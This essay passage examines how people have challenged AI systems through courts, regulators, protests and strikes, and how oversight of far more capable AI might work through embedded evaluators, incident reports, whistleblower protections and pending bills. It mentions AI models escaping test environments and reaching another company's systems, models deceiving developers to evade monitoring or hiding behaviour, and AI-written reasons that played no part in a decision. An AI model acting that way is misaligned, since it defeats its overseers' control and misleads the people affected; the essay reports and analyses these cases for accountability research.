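Most of the withdrawals that Johnson and colleagues studied were the operator's own choice. Those that courts or regulators forced under existing law took much longer, often several years. People usually sue after an operator has refused to make changes, so the courts receive the hardest disputes, and these delays are not a reason for challengers to avoid them. Few operators publicly explained why they gave up a system, and some may have acted because of costs or shareholder pressure.

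### Six ways operators resist

Pi and colleagues examined both sides of each dispute. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit". They added cases from the news and from earlier research, including the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues had studied. Of these 87 candidates, they kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, which they settled by finding and discussing more evidence.

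The team found six kinds of response from the organisations under challenge:

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer |
| Denying or playing down harm | Cruise, a robotaxi company, at first failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet | California suspended its permit |
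| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
| Defending the system | Detroit's police chief blamed poor detective work for the arrest of a pregnant woman after a false face match | A judge dismissed much of her lawsuit, but the police reformed their policies |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Jordan's government would not disclose the poverty indicators behind its cash-aid algorithm | The algorithm stayed in use |
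| Conceding little, or delaying | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse workers, and continued the monitoring | The dispute was still open in 2026 |

The first three arguments failed, but a weak argument can still help an operator because someone has to spend months disproving it. A large company can usually withstand that delay better than a customer or a patient can.

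### Why some disputes end quickly

Pi and colleagues identify five influences on the outcome. Challengers do better if the harm is tangible and traceable to someone, and if they form a visible coalition. The outcome also depends on how much the operator would lose by giving way, which is partly a matter of whether it has a fallback, and on whether anyone can enforce a decision against it. The fifth influence is how challengers frame the problem, for example as one person's bad luck or as part of a pattern.

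The study's central claim is that one of these conditions cannot substitute for another. A large coalition cannot make up for the lack of a forum with power over the operator, and clear proof of harm may achieve little if the operator has no other way of doing the job. The most important condition can also change during a dispute, from tracing the harm at the start to enforcement after a victory, as Idaho's care recipients found.

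In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used an algorithm to decide which staff would receive the first COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of the first 5,000 doses were for medical residents, doctors in training who often treated patients directly. The residents protested, and within days the hospital apologised and let people allocate the vaccines instead, which was an easy change to make.

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda about 20 days after launch. Users had complained about the chatbot's hateful remarks about gay and disabled people, and the company had used personal data from a dating app without consent. A new version appeared in 2022.

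In São Paulo, consumer groups challenged facial recognition in the metro before it had caused much visible harm. A judge suspended the system, but another court lifted the suspension in October 2022 because Brazil's data protection law exempts public security. The authorities had already invested in the system and argued that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. The campaigns against Project Nimbus and for a pause in AI training also received publicity, but they asked companies to break a contract or give up a central part of their business.

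The facts of these cases compare as follows:

| Case | Harm | Could the operator stop cheaply? | Who tried to compel it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Visible | Yes | Nobody | Withdrawn within days |
| Tessa | Visible | Yes | Nobody | Withdrawn within days |
| Lee-Luda | Visible | Yes | A regulator, which fined the company | Suspended, later relaunched |
| São Paulo metro | Mostly feared | No, it said | A judge, whom another court overruled | Unresolved |
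| Idaho care budgets | Visible | No | A federal court | Budgets protected, new tool unfinished |

The table suggests that an enforcing body is necessary only when an operator wants to keep the system. Nobody had to compel Stanford or NEDA. Even when a court issues an order, carrying it out can take years if there is no fallback.

The term "fallback" also needs care, because NEDA had no ready replacement for its chatbot, Tessa, after firing its helpline staff. It could switch Tessa off because nothing else depended on it and no law required the charity to offer a chatbot. The withdrawal was easy for NEDA, but it left people looking for support with fewer sources of help.

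In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, of which 48 had a recorded response. Neither the developer nor the operator was known in 9.4 per cent of all incidents, but in 29 per cent of those with a response. This seems to cast doubt on the importance of being able to trace who is responsible, though most of these incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, videos or voices of real people.

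However, the database's editors counted reactions from parents, police and politicians as responses. In 2023, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The police could not recover the images, but the families' campaign contributed to a state law and a federal one, the Take It Down Act, both passed in 2025. Legislators can change the law even when the culprit is unknown and so cannot pay compensation.

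### How PredPol outlived its name

PredPol grew out of a research project with a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its software used past crime reports to predict where crime was likely each day. Critics objected that it sent police disproportionately to poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020, after a review by their inspector general, and other cities dropped it too.

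The company kept selling the product elsewhere and had contracts with dozens of cities, some previously undisclosed. In 2021 it renamed itself Geolitica and replaced a slogan about predictive policing with one about "community policing". In August 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, told investors it was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023).

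Geolitica planned to close at the end of that year. SoundThinking hired its engineers, began moving its customers to its own patrol software and was acquiring some of its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues treat the sale as a case of "reincarnation" and write that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the prediction algorithms. But The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that SoundThinking denied buying any crime-prediction code. The staff and customers clearly moved, but it is less certain that the original model did. SoundThinking did not need that model to enter the business, because it had already bought HunchLab, another predictive policing company, in 2018.

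Campaigners cannot take all the credit for Geolitica's end, because the product may have been poor. The Markup checked 23,631 predictions the software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most predictions were bound to be wrong. A Plainfield police captain said the department got rid of the software because officers hardly used it.

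### Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

Clearview AI collected people's photos from the internet to build a facial-recognition service for police forces and others. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million for breaking the GDPR. Clearview has largely avoided paying, arguing that European regulators have no power over it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because an American court could have made it pay far more.

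In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview's executives. Managers who want to travel to Europe might worry more about criminal charges than about a fine on a company with no assets there.

Canadian privacy commissioners made more progress by investigating both Clearview and its customer, the national police. Clearview withdrew from Canada in July 2020 and suspended its contract with the police while the investigations were under way. A regulator that cannot act against a foreign developer may still be able to stop local operators from using the developer's product.

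Banning an operator from using a tool also has limits. In 2020, New York's police adopted a policy against using Clearview, but in June 2024 a fire marshal secretly ran a Clearview search for them to identify someone from a protest at Columbia University. A judge dismissed the resulting criminal case a year later, citing misconduct in the surveillance.

### How far to trust the comparisons

All three teams relied on disputes that somebody had written about. Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media and that a few editors supply many of its reports. The database therefore partly reflects what those editors find interesting.

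At least 16 of the 43 cases that Pi and colleagues used are also among the 40 from Johnson and colleagues, so the two studies' findings that publicity helps are partly based on the same disputes.

None of the studies can show how often challenges succeed. Johnson and colleagues counted 24 withdrawals among 40 campaigns, but this is not a success rate. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched another, broader database of 2,109 entries and found 91 abandoned systems, or about 4 per cent, but many of the entries are incidents in which nobody may have demanded a withdrawal.

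Public records also give a distorted picture of why systems are abandoned. Ethical concerns contributed to abandonment in 81 of the 91 cases that Chappidi and Singh found, and 77 of the systems were already in use. When they surveyed people who build or manage AI, the 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned projects and most often blamed problems during development. The survey is very small, but it suggests that many systems are abandoned out of public view, before a campaign could begin.

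Hindsight is a further weakness, because the researchers knew how each dispute had ended when they looked for its causes. When an operator withdrew a system quickly, researchers can infer that the operator must have had a good alternative, as Pi and colleagues did with Tessa. The alternative then seems to explain the withdrawal, although the withdrawal was the main evidence that the alternative was good.

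These researchers openly sympathise with challengers. Johnson and colleagues consulted an advocacy group, and Pi and colleagues offer advice to people contesting AI. Their sympathy could encourage readers to treat every withdrawal as a victory for vulnerable people, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. New Zealand's health service used a score that gave some weight to ethnicity on surgery waiting lists, to offset existing inequalities. Opponents called the score discriminatory. A review found it ethically justifiable, but the service announced in 2024 that it would drop the score. That decision may well have hurt the Māori and Pasifika patients the score was meant to help.

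Some details in these studies are also wrong. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely identified thousands of people as fraudsters, apparently confusing it with the childcare benefits affair. Pi and colleagues code a wage-theft case against McDonald's as resolved within a year but describe it as ongoing in their own summary. Three of the 13 cases they list as resolved within a year, including the pause letter, achieved little or nothing, so a short dispute is not necessarily successful.

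One well-documented case is enough to establish some conclusions. Public pressure can end a system without a court's involvement, an operator can lose and still not comply, and a product can stay on the market after customers reject it. Claims about how often these things happen, or which condition matters most, need a different kind of study.

Such a study would begin with systems in use, before anyone knew which would become controversial. PredPol would have been a good subject because many cities bought much the same product. Suppose 100 cities bought it and 40 of them faced a campaign against it. If 24 of the 40 dropped the software, campaigns would appear to succeed 60 per cent of the time. But if 30 of the other 60 cities also dropped it, the rate without a campaign would be 50 per cent, and campaigns might account for only 10 of those 60 percentage points.

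Even that difference could mislead, since campaigns may be more common in cities whose councils already have doubts. Researchers would need to compare similar cities and record in advance who could compel each police force and what it would use instead. They could test some kinds of help more directly. For example, a legal charity that cannot assist every group could choose by lottery which ones to help with requests for official records, then compare what happens to the systems opposed by groups that did and did not get help.

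## Which ways of contesting could work for far more capable AI

Most of the systems that people have forced operators to withdraw did one job, and some were as simple as Idaho's spreadsheet. Far more capable AI could do most expert work and act in large teams with little supervision, and its developer could use it internally before the public knew it existed. Challengers would still have to notice the harm, trace it to the system and find someone with power over the operator, and each step could become harder.

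Developers already rely on AI for their own research. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Both figures are very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

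Suppose the city in Mrs Lind's case replaces its rent-supplement formula with a team of AI agents. One reads her bank records, another questions her by phone, a third sets the amount and a fourth answers her appeal. She again receives €240 instead of €600. This time the letter gives two pages of reasons, but a language model can write plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. The tribunal has no formula to read, and the city has dismissed the caseworkers who could have redone the calculation.

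Mrs Lind at least knows that she lost €360, who took it and where to appeal. If agents inside an AI company broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the patients might learn only that the hospital had cancelled their appointments.

### Testing each channel

The table gives judgements, based on past disputes, about whether each way of challenging a system would still work for far more capable AI. They assume that the law stays roughly as it is.

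| Channel | Would people know of the harm? | Could they trace it? | Could it compel a change? | Is there a fallback? | Could it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | Yes, if they receive a decision | To the operator | No | Only if trained staff remain | Yes |
| Court | Often only afterwards | Hard without disclosure | Yes | The court may have to wait for one | Seldom |
| Regulator | Only with reports or inspectors | Yes, with access | Yes, within its borders | It may be able to require one | Sometimes |
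| Data access request | Only if they suspect something | For decisions about themselves | Only through a regulator or court | Not needed | Within months |
| Strike | Yes, at their own workplace | Yes | While the employer needs them | AI may replace the strikers | Yes |
| Protest and press | After a leak or visible harm | Roughly | No | Without one, the operator may hold out | Yes |
| Legislation | After some warning | Not needed | Yes | It can require one | Seldom |
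| Refusal by the developer's staff | Yes, before anyone else | Yes | While the developer needs them | AI may replace the staff | Yes |
| Local permission for data centres | Yes | To the site, not the model | Yes, at that site | The developer may build elsewhere | Only before construction |

Appeals and lawsuits work best when a system makes a decision about a particular person. They help much less with a system that a developer uses only internally, because nobody outside receives a decision to appeal. Employees know the most about internal use, but they could lose influence as AI takes over their work.

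The same applies to strikes. If an insurer's software settles 40 per cent of claims and its staff settle the rest, a strike stops 60 per cent of the work. Once the software settles 97 per cent, the same strike stops only 3 per cent, so the insurer can wait for it to end.

### How slow challenges compare with new models

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, followed it with Mythos 5, and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These flagship models came about three and a half months apart on average, though that average covers only two intervals at one company. Ofqual abandoned its grading formula in four days, well within one interval. The SyRI case took 22 months, or about six intervals. Idaho's care recipients sued in 2012, and nearly 50 intervals later they still have no replacement for the formula.

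A challenge to the faults of one model can become outdated before a court hears it. If patients sue over a model that misreads certain scans, the hospital may have replaced it twice before the trial. A ruling about procedure lasts longer. The finding that Idaho's letters had to give reasons would apply equally to a spreadsheet and a team of AI agents, so the procedural arguments that won the early American cases may become more useful as models change faster.

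### Reasons for doubt

Courts usually respond to harm after it has happened. The Robodebt settlements could return money but not restore the lives lost, and a court could remedy even less after a very large disaster. Suing beforehand is difficult in American federal courts because judges do not accept fear of future harm as a sufficient injury. Dutch law lets organisations sue without an individual victim, but they still need to know that a system exists.

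Dependence is a problem that develops more slowly. The Dutch privacy regulator let the tax office keep two systems it wanted to phase out because the office could not do its job properly without them. An agency that had used AI for most of its expert work for ten years might have nobody left who could take over, so a court that found the system unlawful might have to let the agency keep using it.

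*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a deeper reason for doubt. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Institutions also cannot ignore people for long, because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

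AI could remove that need, even if no AI system ever rebels. A company with AI workers has less reason to fear a strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens being educated and productive, much as some oil-rich states depend little on their taxpayers. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to act against a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse, and better surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

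Solving one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government shares out AI profits so that people can live without jobs, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI's autonomy and taxing the revenue it generates, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps because companies and countries that avoid them would gain an advantage. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

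Past disputes support part of this argument. Google's employees had the most influence when AI specialists were scarce, and Hollywood's writers won their AI terms because studios needed scripts. But disabled people in Idaho and benefit claimants in Australia won in court despite having little economic power. Their success required a government that would obey a judge, even if it didn't need their work.

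Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments obey courts partly because they depend on public cooperation. They also warn that if AI drafts and interprets the law, people may no longer be able to understand it. This could weaken courts in the long run. Strikes seem likely to lose their power much sooner, because an employer can replace its workers without changing how the country is governed.

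The argument also assumes uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, identifies as an assumption such accounts share. Wars, shortages, regulation or public opposition could interrupt that progress. But people would lose their leverage once AI became cheaper and better than they are at enough jobs, even if it stopped improving after that.

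### Reasons for hope

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Once researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and organisations must then change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. If AI spreads this slowly, courts and legislatures will have time to deal with the harm.

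This is a good argument about hospitals and benefits offices, which have old records, legal duties and staff to retrain. It is much weaker for AI developers, which can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up work at one developer. Slow adoption elsewhere would not protect the public from an accident inside an AI developer.

Small failures might also give enough warning to prevent large ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in American policy debate after the Mythos announcement in April, because of the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. By December the administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced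 models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Congress moved more slowly. By mid-September its committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Within months, the warnings had changed what the executive did, but they had not yet produced a law that the next administration would have to follow. Warnings from small failures also help only if those failures resemble the large one. A model that hides its behaviour until it can do serious damage might give no warning.

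Local authorities can use their control over land and electricity to refuse a data centre, even if nobody understands the models that would run there. But existing models would keep running, and developers could build elsewhere unless many places refused together.

AI could also help people challenge these systems. Idaho's care recipients needed costly experts and a lot of lawyers' time to reach their settlement. AI agents might check a spreadsheet, compare thousands of decisions and draft the legal papers for far less money. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with other AI systems.

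Such tools cannot examine records that the operator refuses to release, so they would help most after a court or regulator has ordered disclosure. The operator could also use AI, perhaps a stronger model, to prepare its defence. And someone challenging an AI company might have to rely on a model that company built.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When the public cannot see a system, others may have to question it on the public's behalf, but this does not automatically give people more power. Metcalf and colleagues describe a 2022 settlement in which Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to change how Facebook showed housing adverts. Meta paid a fine and accepted court supervision, but Facebook users gained no new right to information or to sue. New York City's law on automated hiring, by contrast, makes employers tell applicants about the software and publish independent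 bias audits.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

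Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove non-public information, but METR may disclose the removal and say whether a finding depends heavily on the missing material.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster training method could worsen the race between developers. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

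METR has shown that it will disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed and four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which shows that even evaluators who work inside a company's offices can fall behind.

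METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". It has much more access now, but it still cannot order Anthropic to do anything. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgement like an ombudsman, but someone else has to impose the consequences.

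OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay may be harmless if it gives the company time to fix a security hole, but it could also keep a warning from the public until after a model is released.

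These arrangements began as company decisions, but the government has started to push for them. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

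To make harm easier to discover, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so this is one of the few processes that an affected person can start. But the reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, beginning in 2027.

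The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. A federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm but omitted that kind of deception. A model that broke into another company's network without deceiving its developer or causing any injury or loss might count under the federal draft but not the state laws.

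Such a break-in has already happened. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand from being fired for warning the government. The main federal whistleblower law covers only government employees. Private-sector protections mostly concern specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal.

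The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would give federal protection to AI company employees who raise safety concerns. It would not protect someone who went public because reporting to the company or government had failed, a gap that AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would close. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, also wants courts to step in once there is reasonable cause to believe that a company has retaliated, rather than only after the employee has won. Because AI develops quickly, protection that takes effect only after a long case may not persuade many people to speak up.

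### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced AI, and that none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

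The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before public release. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with AI that improves itself, because the government could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

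Affected people would gain most from SAFE's liability rules, which would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer without waiting for a regulator. Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The prospect of paying damages might make developers more careful, though no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

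The timetable is SAFE's main weakness. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about five flagship models in that time. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

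Developers are also trying to shape the rules, and a company that welcomes evaluators into its offices can still resist giving anyone the power to overrule it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

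### Asking the public how models should behave

Some developers have asked members of the public to help write the principles that guide their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one small model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the other and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

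The exercise had a small effect on a real product. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from this research. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Where their views differed from its rules, it adopted some changes and declined others.

In both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to use, so this was consultation rather than contestation. A citizens' assembly, in which people selected by lot hear evidence before they vote, might produce more considered advice on harder questions, such as whether a developer should let AI run its research. The developer could still ignore that advice unless a law required it to respond.

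The arrangements differ in what they offer someone outside the company:

| Arrangement | Can affected people start it? | Can they see the findings? | Can anyone force a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | The conclusions, but not all the evidence | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Yes, subject to redactions and delays | No |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Yes, by filing a report | Only yearly summaries | The state can penalise a failure to report |
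| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | No, only employees | Only if someone makes the warning public | It protects the employee but does not stop the model |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR (bills) | No | Depends on the final rules | The government could block a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, by suing after harm | Partly, through lawsuits | The government could block a model, and courts could award damages |
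| Public input on model behaviour | Only if the company asks them | Usually | No |

American environmental law offers one way to give people more influence over those who act for them. Opponents of a large construction project can demand accurate documents and make the authorities consider not building it. Metcalf and colleagues want people affected by algorithms to have similar rights to see a developer's assessment and challenge the regulator's judgement in court. For example, if the Commerce Department approved a model despite its evaluators' warnings, a patients' group could ask a judge whether the department had good reasons. The judge could read the confidential parts of the assessment in private, as European courts already can with trade secrets.

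Such lawsuits could also delay useful systems, as opponents of railways, housing and wind farms have often used environmental reviews to delay those projects. Strict deadlines for filing and deciding cases would reduce the delay. They would also help the challengers, who would gain little from a judgment that arrived after newer models had replaced the one in dispute.
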